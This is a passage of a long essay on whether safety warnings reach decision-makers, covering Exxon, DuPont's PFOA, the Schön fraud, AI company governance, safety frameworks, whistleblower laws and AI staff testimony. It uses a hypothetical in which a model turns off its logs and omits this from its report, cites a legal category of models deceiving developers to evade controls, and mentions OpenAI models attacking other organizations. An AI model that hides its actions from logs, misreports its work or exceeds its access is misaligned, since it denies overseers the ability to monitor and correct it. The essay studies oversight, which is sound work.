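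ExxonMobil replied in 2023 that people who say "Exxon knew" are wrong in their conclusions. It pointed to a 2019 ruling in which a New York judge cleared it of misleading investors and praised its staff. But that case was about how the company had accounted for the future cost of climate rules, and the judge didn't decide whether it had misled the public about the science. The company's better argument is that it can hardly have kept the science secret, because its scientists published dozens of peer-reviewed papers on the subject, including five of the twelve documents with projections. Exxon and Mobil were also separate companies until 1999, and many of the earlier newspaper advertisements casting doubt on climate science were Mobil's. But Raymond's statements can't be attributed to Mobil, because he had run Exxon since 1993.

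Supran and Oreskes aren't neutral. They disclose that they have given expert input to lawsuits against oil companies and supported campaigns to sell oil shares. Their sympathies matter less for their temperature comparison, which anyone can repeat, than for their choice of which public statements to quote.

Scientists at Exxon noticed the climate hazard and raised it, and managers heard them, but the company did not act on the concern. It is less clear what action would have involved, because if Exxon had pumped less oil, its rivals would have sold more. Competition did not, however, force Exxon's chief executives to call climate science too weak to support predictions after the company's own scientists had made good ones.

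### How lawsuits can create a pattern

In these cases, well-funded company scientists or doctors recognized a hazard early, but their concern did not carry through to the company's decisions. If that is typical, long-term funding helps a company notice hazards but does little to make it act on them. The statistics on investor pressure suggest that money also affects whether a company acts, but through the parent company's finances rather than the lab's funding.

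The pattern could also come from the way these papers became public. Suppose, as an invented example, that company labs face 1,000 hazards and notice 300 in time, and the companies fix 270 of those. Lawyers sue over the 30 that the companies ignored, and they find in every archive that the company knew about the hazard. Anyone who read only those archives would conclude that labs always notice hazards and companies never act on them, even though the labs noticed 30% of hazards and the companies fixed 90% of those.

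A fair test would start with a list of hazards chosen without regard to what the companies did, such as every industrial chemical that a government later restricted. Researchers could add the chemicals that makers withdrew on their own, then check how early each maker's scientists knew of the danger. Nobody seems to have done this across industries.

A smaller comparison is already possible between 3M and DuPont, which shared their toxicology results on PFOA. In 2000, after talks with EPA, 3M announced that it would stop making PFOA and related chemicals, while DuPont decided to make its own supply. 3M did not act quickly, since its researchers had found such chemicals in fish in the 1970s, according to *Pediatric effects of forever chemicals may last for a long time*. But the two companies had much the same knowledge, so what their scientists knew can't explain their opposite decisions.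 Commercial interest might, because DuPont needed PFOA to make Teflon.

### The Schön fraud at Bell Labs

By the late 1990s Bell Labs had lost its protected funding. A court settlement had broken up AT&T in 1984, and in 1996 the labs became part of Lucent Technologies, a new company that sold telephone equipment. Natelson's supervisor told him that no other workplace could match the labs, but warned that the company might dismiss everyone the next day. The scandal that followed concerns research integrity rather than physical safety, but it is relevant here because people inside the lab had doubts and managers were slow to pursue them.

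Jan Hendrik Schön joined Bell Labs as a young physicist in 1998. He soon reported that organic crystals and plastics could work as superconductors and lasers, and that he had made transistors from single molecules. He was talked about as a possible Nobel Prize winner, and by Natelson's account he published about sixteen papers in 2000 alone, with no technician, student or assistant.

In May 2002 Bell Labs appointed a committee of five scientists, most of them from outside, to investigate possible misconduct in the work of its physicist Jan Hendrik Schön and his coauthors. The committee's *Report of the Investigation Committee on the Possibility of Scientific Misconduct* (Beasley, Datta and colleagues, 2002) found misconduct by Schön in 16 of 24 allegations. Schön had made and measured almost all the devices alone. No colleague had witnessed any of the most important results, he had deleted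 nearly all the raw data, and no working device was left. The committee cleared his coauthors of misconduct but couldn't decide whether one of them should have checked more. Physics Today's *Investigation Finds that One Lucent Physicist Engaged in Scientific Misconduct* (2002) describes a graph with two curves, supposedly from separate measurements, in which one was the other multiplied by 3.96, except at a single point. Schön admitted mistakes but maintained that he had observed the effects he reported.

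The warning signs had come much earlier. In June 2000 he published a spectacular result in a field where Bell Labs had several of the world's leading experts, and according to Natelson none of them had seen the paper beforehand. A colleague from outside a project was supposed to read every paper before it left the lab. In October 2001, Natelson, by then at Rice University, told a theorist from Bell Labs that two new papers made no physical sense. The theorist wasn't worried, a reaction Natelson came to call the "But he's a genius" response.

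Cherry Murray, who directed the lab's physical science research, told Physics Today that management learned of some problems that same autumn and attributed them to sloppiness and poor record-keeping. The decisive evidence reached management through physicists outside the lab. *Engineering Ethics* reports that several Bell Labs researchers, who stayed anonymous, found matching data in different papers and took it to Lydia Sohn, a physicist at Princeton, in April 2002. She and Paul McEuen of Cornell found more and told Bell Labs' managers on May 10. The committee was at work within weeks, and Bell Labs fired Schön as soon as the committee reported in September.

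Managers had therefore heard a concern about seven months before the investigation, but had understood it as a record-keeping problem. Physics Today doesn't explain why the researchers went to an outsider. They may have feared the reaction within their own organization, or just wanted a second opinion from someone who knew the field.

Money trouble probably contributed. Lucent's share price fell by a factor of about 40 between late 1999 and 2002, and managers were busy with layoffs and splitting up the company. CERN Courier's *Plastic Fantastic* (2010), a review of a book on the affair, says the book makes a good case that the lab's finances played a part. The committee's summary of its findings doesn't mention them, and Natelson was writing from memory sixteen years later. A government laboratory in Berkeley, which had no share price, discovered a fabricated result of its own at about the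 same time. Schön also benefited from the independence that long-term funding had made normal at Bell Labs, which had trusted its researchers to work alone for decades and continued to do so after much of its internal review had disappeared.

Publication exposed him because physicists outside his lab could try to repeat his experiments and compare his graphs with one another. This check is weaker wherever a company limits what its staff may publish.

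### Owners who lived beside the powder mills

DuPont started out making gunpowder, an obviously dangerous business. In 1802 Éleuthère Irénée du Pont began building mills on the Brandywine River in Delaware, and he lived with his family on the hillside above them. An explosion in 1818 killed more than thirty people and injured his wife. The mills had three thick stone walls, with a light roof and a light front facing the river, so that a blast would go out over the water instead of into the next building. By company tradition, no worker could enter a new or rebuilt mill until a senior manager had run it himself. Explosions also killed two members of the family, Alexis du Pont in 1857 and Lammot du Pont in 1884.

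The arrangement gave the people who set the safety budget a personal reason to spend money on safety. A manager who had to start the machinery himself would want workers to tell him about a loose bearing. That should help a safety concern get through all four stages.

It is hard to say how much this helped. The Brandywine works had 288 explosions, which killed 228 people, before they closed in 1921. That is almost two deaths a year, but without comparable figures for other powder makers, we can't tell whether DuPont was safer. The company later sold safety advice to other businesses, so it also had a reason to keep telling the story.

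Sharing a danger is most likely to make executives careful when the harm is sudden and has an obvious cause. Midgley kept promoting leaded gasoline even after he had lead poisoning. Executives breathed the exhaust like everyone else but couldn't feel it harming them. In the case of PFOA, DuPont's directors didn't share the danger from the contaminated wells near the plant, because they were hundreds of miles away in Delaware.

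AI executives share only some of the dangers their companies create. If a future model caused a worldwide catastrophe, they and their families would suffer with everyone else, and several of them have said publicly that this could happen. But while a du Pont who repaired his mill removed most of the risk to himself, an AI executive who stops may remove little. If seven AI companies contributed equally to the chance of a catastrophe, he would remove only a seventh of the danger to his own family and give up all of the profit. He may also expect a rival to take his place, which would leave the danger unchanged. More ordinary harms, such as a break-in at a hospital's computers or a fraud against pensioners, mostly fall on people he will never meet.

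A modern version of the old rule might require a company to run each new model on its own payroll, email and accounts before selling it. If the model then turned off its logs, the executives would be among the first to suffer. This would work only for harms that stay inside the company. The river in front of a powder mill on the Brandywine gave outsiders some protection, but a model with internet access could hurt them on its first day of internal use.

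## The rules AI companies have written for themselves, and the laws on whistleblowing

DuPont's toxicologists could warn their managers about PFOA but couldn't make them act. OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to prevent this problem by giving some authority over the company to people who don't profit directly from its launches. Their founding documents and published rules show who holds that authority. It is harder to tell whether this arrangement works, because the companies have rarely had to use it in public.

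### OpenAI's three legal forms

OpenAI started in December 2015 as a nonprofit lab with $1 billion in pledges, so that it wouldn't need to earn anyone a return. In a 2018 charter it promised to stop competing and start helping if another careful project came close to building AI that could outperform people at most economically valuable work. By 2026 several other companies were at the frontier, and OpenAI was competing with all of them. (A company can always keep such a promise on paper by deciding that none of its rivals is careful enough.)

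OpenAI raised only about $130 million in donations, far too little to train large models. In 2019 it therefore set up a for-profit company under the nonprofit's control and capped what investors could earn. The first investors could receive up to 100 times their money, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. The cap would therefore matter only if the company became an extraordinary success. Microsoft invested $1 billion that summer and much more later.

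In October 2025 OpenAI's for-profit became a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares and no cap on investors' returns. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares and kept the right to appoint and remove the company's directors. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who could have opposed the change, obtained further conditions. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a model's release, and on safety questions the directors must consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' profits.

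The Foundation has a financial interest in avoiding delays, though. Its stake was worth roughly $130 billion at the time, so a delay that took 2% off the share price would have cost it $2.6 billion. The directors wouldn't pocket that money, which is for charity, but they could sincerely conclude that it would do more good than the delay.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

The nonprofit's board had used its strongest power, the legal right to dismiss the chief executive, two years earlier under the capped-profit structure. On November 17, 2023, four of its six members dismissed Altman, stating that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". The four were Sutskever and three outside directors who owned no shares in the company.

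The dismissal lasted five days. Microsoft, which had promised OpenAI about $13 billion and supplied its computers, offered jobs to Altman and any colleagues who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Sutskever, who by then regretted his vote, signed it too. Investors had been about to buy employees' shares at an $86 billion valuation, and the dismissal put that sale in doubt. Altman returned, and three of the four directors who had voted against him left the board.

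The board formally controlled the company, but it couldn't train or run a model without the staff and Microsoft's computers. It also weakened its position by giving Microsoft almost no warning and the staff no example of what Altman had concealed. It might have kept more support with a full explanation, so its failure doesn't prove that every such attempt would fail. The letter is also poor evidence of what employees thought about safety, since they had shares to sell and colleagues who were signing.

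The participants disagree about why OpenAI's board removed Altman. Helen Toner, one of the outside directors, said in a 2024 podcast interview that Altman had withheld information for years. By her account, the board learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, and Altman repeatedly gave the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Sutskever testified in 2025, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, that he had written the outside directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying and of setting executives against each other. Much of the memo was secondhand. WilmerHale, a law firm that reviewed the affair for OpenAI, concluded in March 2024 that the cause was a breakdown of trust, and that concerns about product safety or the pace of development had played no part. It also found that Altman's conduct hadn't required his removal. OpenAI published only a summary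 of the review.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to. If directors can't rely on what the chief executive tells them about safety reviews, they may have no specific dangerous product to point to, but they also can't hear about one. In terms of the four stages, concerns could then reach the chief executive but not the board.

Dismissing a chief executive is also a clumsy way to delay a launch. The Safety and Security Committee can instead hold back a single model, which threatens nobody's job and puts much less of the staff's money at risk, so employees and investors would have less reason to revolt.

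### Anthropic's trust and Google DeepMind's parent

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could at first elect one of the company's five directors, and it now elects most of the board. The trust's members own no shares in the company. The trust can't order Anthropic to stop a release, but it can replace directors, who can replace the chief executive.

When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it said that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic considered the arrangement an experiment and wanted a way to correct mistakes, but stockholders could also use the provision to weaken the trust in a dispute. As far as is known, the trust has used its powers only for ordinary appointments, such as that of Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings in 2025. These don't show whether it could withstand the kind of pressure that OpenAI's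 board faced.

Google DeepMind has no comparable overseer. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, it agreed to set up an ethics board but never made the members public. DeepMind's founders then spent years negotiating for a more independent legal structure, but the talks ended in 2021 without one. Google merged the lab with its other main AI group, Google Brain, in 2023. A disagreement over a launch therefore goes to the managers of Alphabet, whose two founders hold a majority of the votes. Alphabet's advertising income can fund the lab for a long time, but nobody outside the ordinary chain of command has a published right to stop it.

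### Who can stop a release

Most leading AI companies have also published a safety framework, which sets out the dangers the company tests for and what it does when it finds them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared twelve of these documents for SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management. The table shows how five of them divide up authority. Naver is a South Korean internet company.

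| Company | Who decides | Who advises, checks or overrules |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (version of May 2025) | Chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer | The board and the trust receive the safety reports |
| OpenAI | Company leadership | A Safety Advisory Group recommends; a board committee can reverse the decision |
| Google DeepMind | "Appropriate corporate governance bodies", which it doesn't name | Not specified |
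| Microsoft | Designated senior executives | Internal audit |
| Naver | The board or its risk management committee | Not clearly separate from the decision |

OpenAI's rules provide the clearest power to overrule management, although they also allow its leadership to decide without the advisory group. At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer approves launches and also oversees whether the company follows its framework. Stelling and colleagues couldn't tell whether this officer is meant to make decisions or to check them. The Navy's submarine program avoids this problem by making one group responsible for requirements and another for inspection. Seven of the twelve companies don't mention internal audit, and eight have no executive responsible for risk.

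This authority matters little if a danger falls outside the framework. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a nonprofit that tests AI models, lists the dangers each company tracks. OpenAI tracked biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. Google DeepMind also tracked misalignment, meaning a model that pursues goals its developers didn't intend. The engineer with the eleven strange runs could report them as possible misalignment under Google DeepMind's framework, but under OpenAI's she would first have to connect them to one of the listed dangers.

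The companies' promises to stop have also weakened. In December 2025, METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve frameworks and for halting development in eight. In February 2026, Anthropic removed its commitment to pause even if other companies did not, arguing that if it stopped alone, less careful developers would set the pace. The race model by Armstrong and colleagues gives this argument some support, since a careful team that drops out leaves the race to the others. But every company can make the same argument, and if they all act on it, none of them will stop.

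Anthropic at least explained the change at length. The AI company xAI, now SpaceXAI, revised its framework in August 2025 and gave no reasons. According to Stelling and colleagues, the revision dropped a commitment to have outsiders test the company's safeguards and replaced "would" with "may" throughout. With that wording, an engineer can no longer hold her managers to the actions the framework describes.

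### How staff can report a problem

In January, OpenAI (2026) published a revised Raising Concerns Policy, which covers AI safety as well as breaches of law and company rules, and forbids retaliation. Staff can report concerns to a manager, to human resources, compliance or legal, or to an anonymous line that has been open 24 hours a day since April 2024. They may also report to government agencies, including California's attorney general.

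The announcement is less clear about who handles reports. The compliance, legal, employee relations and security teams review possible violations of law or policy, and some cases may reach the board's audit committee. OpenAI does not list an AI safety team among these reviewers. A lawyer can judge a harassment complaint but would need help to decide what eleven missing logs mean. The policy also requires employees to keep trade secrets confidential except where the law protects a disclosure. Unpublished test results could well count as trade secrets, so the engineer could take hers to a regulator but probably not to a newspaper.

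Anthropic's framework of May 2025 was narrower in purpose but more specific about where reports go. Staff could anonymously tell the Responsible Scaling Officer that the company had broken its own framework, and complaints about that officer went to a board member. Anthropic also promised not to use agreements that stop people from criticizing it over safety. Such agreements had caused a dispute at OpenAI in 2024. Microsoft's framework offers anonymity and protection from retaliation, and xAI's protects staff who warn government agencies of imminent threats to the public.

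A channel for reporting breaches doesn't cover dangers that no rule forbids. At Chernobyl, no rule forbade running the reactor at low power, so an operator who worried about it would have had no violation to report. OpenAI's broader wording is better in this respect.

As of mid-2025, no leading AI company had published figures on how often staff use these channels or what happens afterwards. A count of reports alone would be misleading, as it was with the nurses' drug errors. It would be more informative to know what share of reports led to a change, and how many of the people who made them were still at the company a year later.

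### What the scorecards measure

Stelling and colleagues scored each framework on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. A company gets 0% on a criterion that its framework never mentions and 100% for an exemplary commitment, and vague wording such as "we may consider" lowers the score. One or two researchers made the first assessment and two others checked it.

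The twelve companies' scores were low, with a median of 18%. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. A company that copied its competitors' best commitment on every criterion would have scored 54%, so most companies could have done much better without writing any new commitments. All twelve scored zero on promising not to interfere with what outside evaluators write.

One criterion covered whether staff can speak up. Anthropic and G42, a technology group in Abu Dhabi, scored 90%, and Microsoft and xAI scored 75%. OpenAI scored 25%, partly because its framework contains no promise against retaliation. Its separate Raising Concerns Policy does contain one, but Stelling and colleagues chose to assess only the frameworks, so the score is misleading as a measure of the company's overall policies.

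A framework can also make a company look more careful than it is. xAI promised in its framework to share test results, then released its Grok 4 model without the usual report. The study acknowledges that its scores don't distinguish a careful company with a thin document from a careless one with a detailed document. SaferAI also disclosed that it had helped write G42's framework, which came third. G42's score may well be fair, but it would be more convincing from an independent rater.

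The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for strict limits on advanced AI, looks at a wider range of evidence in its AI Safety Index. For the July 2026 edition, seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public documents, press reports and a survey of the companies. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports a C+ for Anthropic, a C for OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and failing grades for DeepSeek, xAI and the French company Mistral. The reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause.

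Only five of the nine companies answered the survey, and all three that failed were among the four that didn't answer. If answering had nothing to do with grades, that would happen about one time in 21. Careless companies may be less willing to answer, or the reviewers may have given low grades where they lacked information. Mistral told Axios that the index penalizes companies that release open weights, whose customers add their own safeguards. That is a reasonable complaint about some indicators, but it doesn't explain why Mistral didn't answer the survey.

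### Do the scores follow organizational form?

The twelve companies in the framework study fall into three rough groups by ownership. Each group's score is a simple average of the scores that Stelling and colleagues gave its companies.

| Ownership in 2025 | Companies | Overall score | Governance score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private, with an overseer chosen for its mission | Anthropic, OpenAI | 34% | 42% |
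| Listed company or part of one | Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, NVIDIA, Naver | 17% | 19% |
| Other private company | G42, xAI, Magic, Cohere | 15% | 18% |

The two companies with a nonprofit or a trust above them took the top two places. If places were random, any two given companies would have a 1 in 66 chance of doing so. But patterns like this are easy to find after seeing the results, and the two cases aren't independent. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and both companies recruited people who already worried about AI. Those people's beliefs may explain both the legal form and the detailed framework.

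Being publicly listed seems to make little difference, which fits the evidence from private-equity buyouts that the type of owner is a poor guide. Google DeepMind scored 12% on governance and Meta 15%, although Alphabet and Meta have had audit committees and compliance departments for years. Stelling and colleagues suggest that such companies may not have applied their experience to AI, or may have left it out of their frameworks. Ownership also predicts very little about speaking up, where the four best companies are a trust-controlled startup, a software giant, an Emirati group and a company Musk controls.

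A company can also change its legal form. xAI started in 2023 as a public benefit corporation and gave up that status the next year without announcing it.

The scorecards are much less useful for testing the effect of secrecy. They are based largely on what companies publish, so a secretive company gets a poor score however it treats its staff. DeepSeek isn't in the SaferAI study because it has published no safety framework.

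Outside auditors could check what happens in practice. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose that auditors use a company's internal records and interviews with staff to examine how it makes safety decisions. Auditors could compare twenty launch decisions with the warnings that came before them, which would show how many warnings got lost and where. The proposal has four levels of assurance, of which current practice reaches at most the first, and the two highest aren't feasible yet. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues also warn that auditors who depend on a company for payment may go easy on it, which was part of the problem with Boeing's certification staff.

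### Whistleblower law in December 2026

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, turned some of these promises into legal duties. METR (2026) explains that a large developer must publish a safety framework and can be fined up to $1 million each time it breaks its own rules. A company can avoid breaking a rule by making it vaguer, so the law may reward rewording like xAI's. The fine is also small for these companies, since OpenAI took in $1 million about every 40 minutes in 2025.

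| Law | Status in December 2026 | Protection for staff who report |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force | Staff who handle the most serious risks may report catastrophic dangers; all employees may report violations |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | None of its own |
| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Similar to California's, with more places to report |
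| EU AI Act and its code of practice | In force; enforceable since August 2026 | EU whistleblower law protects staff with contracts under EU law |
| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act | A bill, introduced in May 2025 | Would protect reports of a "substantial and specific" danger |

Suppose the engineer works in California, her managers ignore the eleven runs, and she wants to tell the attorney general. SB 53 protects her only if she is a "covered employee", someone responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. As a tester she probably is, but the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that it is unclear exactly who qualifies. A colleague who found the same logs while fixing a server might not.

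She must then have reasonable cause to believe that the danger is catastrophic, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It would be hard to argue that eleven programming jobs point to a danger of that size. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, prefer the federal bill's wording because courts haven't required a catastrophe before a danger counts as substantial and specific.

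She may have a second route. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, including cases where a model deceives its developer to get around its controls. A model turning off a log and leaving that out of its report closely resembles such a case, but the law counts it only if it shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. If it does and the company doesn't report it, the company has broken the law, and any employee may report the violation.

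SB 53 requires the company to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel for covered employees. According to Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, the company must give the person who made a report monthly updates and share reports with its directors at least quarterly, excluding any director accused of wrongdoing. These duties address the third stage, which most anti-retaliation laws ignore. However, if someone reports a concern a week before a launch, the monthly update could come after it.

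Before passing the law, legislators removed contractors from its whistleblower protections and lowered the maximum fine, which had been $10 million, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. Contractors do much of the testing in many software companies, and a company can usually end their contracts more easily than it can fire employees.

New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower provisions (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026), but the state's general whistleblower law already covers some dangers that aren't illegal. Illinois's law may go furthest. METR notes that it names no particular recipient for reports of violations, so it might protect an employee who goes to the press. From 2028 the law will also require yearly outside audits, which will check whether a company followed its own procedures but not whether its models are safe.

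In the EU, companies that signed the code of practice, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have also agreed to let staff challenge decisions about risk and to remind them every year of their protections. Meta declined to sign and must show in some other way that it complies with the AI Act.

According to Legisletter's *S. 1792*, the federal bill would let a worker anywhere in the United States who suffered retaliation get her job back and receive twice her lost pay. The page showed no progress since the bill went to a Senate committee in May 2025. In June 2026, the bill's sponsor, Senator Chuck Grassley, offered nearly the same text as an amendment to the yearly defense bill. That version also covers contractors. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would let the federal government stop a release and would override state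 AI laws. But unless that draft had strong whistleblower rules of its own, it could leave the engineer with less protection than she has now.

These laws may help, since injuries fell when American states restricted retaliatory firing. But they protect a whistleblower after she has spoken up, and don't require anyone to decide whether she was right.

### How the nuclear regulator handles dissent

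Hastings-Woodhouse distinguishes between channels that only make sure leaders know about a disagreement and channels that require someone to resolve it. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects nuclear plants, has a channel of the second kind. In its Differing Professional Opinions process, an employee submits a technical objection and a panel of three people reviews it. The panel members should have relevant expertise and come from outside the employee's chain of command. The employee can stay anonymous by having a colleague represent them, and can appeal the decision.

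At an AI company, such a panel would have to explain in writing why eleven disabled logs were or weren't a reason to wait, and could not close the matter as "under investigation". The next engineer who saw the same behavior could then check whether the explanation still held.

The procedure is slow. In 2013 Michael Peck, who had been the NRC's senior inspector at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, used it to argue that the plant should shut down until its owner proved it could withstand nearby earthquake faults. The panel disagreed, and he lost his appeal in September 2014, more than a year after he filed. An AI company might release several models in that time, so it would need a panel that could answer within days. Hastings-Woodhouse also notes that fear of retaliation has kept people from using government dissent channels, and that retaliation has sometimes happened even though most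 agencies forbid it.

### A government project that any engineer could stop

Hastings-Woodhouse adapts this procedure for a single US government project to build AI that matches humans at all mental work, without taking a position on whether the government should start one. The proposal adds a much faster remedy, modeled on the cord that any Toyota factory worker can pull to stop the production line.

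Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run by asking one designated person, who would have to comply. That person would have no contact with the model while on duty, in case it had learned to manipulate people. Staff would have to justify the halt to the project's auditors within about an hour, and more senior people would have to approve a longer pause. If the concern remained unresolved, a board of technical experts would decide.

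False alarms might waste less time than managers fear. If 500 people each stopped a run by mistake once every two years, for an hour each time, the project would lose 250 hours a year, or just under 3% of its running time. Sabotage is a more serious worry, because a spy on the staff could also use the power to stop runs. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests instead letting staff request a pause, which the auditors must review quickly. That would protect better against spies but would be too slow for a danger that developed within minutes.

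The board would also vote at fixed points, such as before training starts, before staff use a model internally, and before a model gets access to more systems. At each point the technical team would have to present evidence that it was safe to continue, and a large majority of the board would have to agree. Thiokol's engineers also thought the burden should be to prove that going ahead was safe. Congress would give the board its authority by law, so its decisions would bind the project, whereas the scientists who advised on the use of the atomic bomb in 1945 could only make recommendations.

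Nobody yet knows how to produce convincing evidence that models far more capable than today's are safe. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts this and concludes that pauses are likely to be necessary. But a government would probably start such a project because it feared that a rival country would get there first, and a pause would make that fear worse. Congress could then change the board's powers, much as AI companies rewrote their promises to stop when competition made those promises harder to keep.

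## What AI company staff have said

A company can publish a policy that engineers' warnings will be heard, but usually only the engineer who gave a warning knows whether anyone heard it. Since 2024, researchers at AI companies have resigned publicly, signed open letters and talked to journalists about what happened to their concerns. Most of this testimony is about OpenAI, some is about Anthropic, and very little is about other companies. Academics have also interviewed staff at a wider range of technology companies.

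### Growth and turnover

Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who left OpenAI on good terms after about a year, wrote in a July 2025 essay that the company had grown from a little over 1,000 people to more than 3,000 while he was there. By the time he left, he was in the top 30% by length of service, so roughly 70% of the staff had been there for less than about a year. David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned in October 2026 after three and a half years, which made him "among the longest-tenured employees at the company", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). Such fast growth makes problems harder to notice, because an engineer who sees odd test runs is less likely to learn that they fit a pattern if hardly anyone around her worked on last year's model.

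Daniel Kokotajlo, who had resigned from OpenAI's governance team, said in August 2024 that nearly half of the company's staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI) had left (Fortune, 2024). He thought the company was marginalizing people who focused on the dangers of AGI. OpenAI didn't respond to Fortune's request for comment.

OpenAI also dissolved several of these teams. In May 2024 it closed its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI much smarter than people, just after both of the team's leaders resigned (Salib, 2024, *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously*). Obsolete's *End of an Era* reports that OpenAI closed its AGI readiness team later that year, when the team's head, Miles Brundage, left. In February 2026 it dismantled a team responsible for keeping AGI beneficial to everyone, according to Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026).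 OpenAI said it was integrating the Superalignment staff into other research teams and described the 2026 change as routine reorganization.

OpenAI's reply is reasonable up to a point. A safety researcher who works alongside the people training a model will probably notice odd behavior sooner than one in a separate department. But she then reports to a manager who has a launch date to meet, and the company loses a second route for her warning to reach senior leadership. For this reason, the US Navy keeps its submarine program's technical authority separate from the program managers.

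Reorganizations can weaken safety even if nobody intends it. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin, Smart and Katila interviewed 25 people whose job was to bring ethical concerns into product development at technology companies. The interviewees said that frequent reorganizations cut them off from the colleagues and knowledge they relied on. Someone who had spent months persuading one product manager to take bias testing seriously might have to start again with a new one.

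### Money and computing power

When OpenAI set up the Superalignment team in July 2023, it promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to use over four years. Jan Leike, who led the team with Sutskever, resigned in May 2024. He wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". The National's *Former OpenAI executive says safety has taken a backseat* (2024) reported that he believed his disagreements with the company's leaders had reached a breaking point, and that he called for cultural change. Fortune reported that month, citing half a dozen people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and never came close to providing the promised share. Altman agreed with Leike that the company had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing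 it.

The promise was also smaller than it sounded, because it covered only the computing power OpenAI had already secured. Suppose that was 100 units in 2023. The team would get 20 units, or 5 a year if it spread them evenly over four years. If the company had 300 units to use the following year, the team's share would be less than 2%. A company that wanted safety research to keep up with its products would also have to promise a share of the computing power it buys later.

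Leike was a senior researcher at OpenAI, so his concern had reached people with authority. By his account, they did not act on it when doing so meant giving up computing power that the products also needed. OpenAI could settle much of this dispute by publishing how much computing power the team received.

By 2026, planned stock listings had added to the pressure. In September, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) described both OpenAI and Anthropic as struggling to balance safety research against winning customers before they went public. In November, more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates spoke to Axios. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported that many staff no longer believed their employers could safely release their strongest models,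 and that some feared executives would choose profit over safety. OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back even at a cost, and that it had already delayed part of a recent model's training to improve security.

These sources were mostly predicting what executives would do. Insiders' predictions are useful, but they are weaker evidence than Leike's complaint, which was about computing power his team had already failed to get.

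### Launch dates

The clearest account of a rushed launch concerns GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. In July, The Washington Post reported that the company had squeezed its tests for catastrophic risks into one week to meet the launch date, and had invited staff to a launch party before it knew the results. One person on the testing team conceded that this wasn't the best way to do it. OpenAI said that it hadn't cut corners, but that the launch had been stressful for its teams. The tester and the company could both be right, because tired people can complete every item on a checklist and still miss what a result means.

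Robinson described this as OpenAI's normal way of working. He had led the drafting of its current safety framework and overseen the safety reports for twelve major releases, according to 爱范儿's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026). In an essay for The Atlantic, he called his former colleagues smart and hardworking but wrote that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" without enough care, as quoted in Constantin's *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (2026). He wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear power plants, where slow planning and layers of backup keep one person's mistake from causing a disaster.

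He mainly criticized iterative deployment, the practice of releasing models in steps and fixing the problems that emerge in use. He argued that an approach based on trial and error "guarantees periodic failures", and that these failures grow as the models become more capable. If each new model fails half as often as the one before, but each failure does three times as much damage, the expected damage rises by 50% with every model, even though the company can truthfully report that failures are becoming rarer.

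The case for iterative deployment is that millions of users find problems that no tester would think of, and that a company that kept its models internal for years would have less practice at correcting them. This argument is strong when failures are small and reversible, like a chatbot flattering its users, but much weaker for a model that could break into other companies' computers, because the company would be learning from failures that harm outsiders. OpenAI told Bloomberg that it was tightening security in its test systems, working more with outside testers and making sure that its models didn't become more capable than it could safely manage. In the week that Robinson left, it also shelved a launch after the model failed the company's own safety tests, so safety concerns do sometimes override its launch schedule.

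In 2026, months before OpenAI's models attacked other organizations that summer, two employees emailed top executives to say that the company wasn't monitoring its newest models properly during tests. Executives answered that testing had to move as fast as possible to keep the release on time, according to *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) in The New York Times, whose reporters saw messages from the exchange. OpenAI says it is committed to safety and acts promptly on problems that people report.

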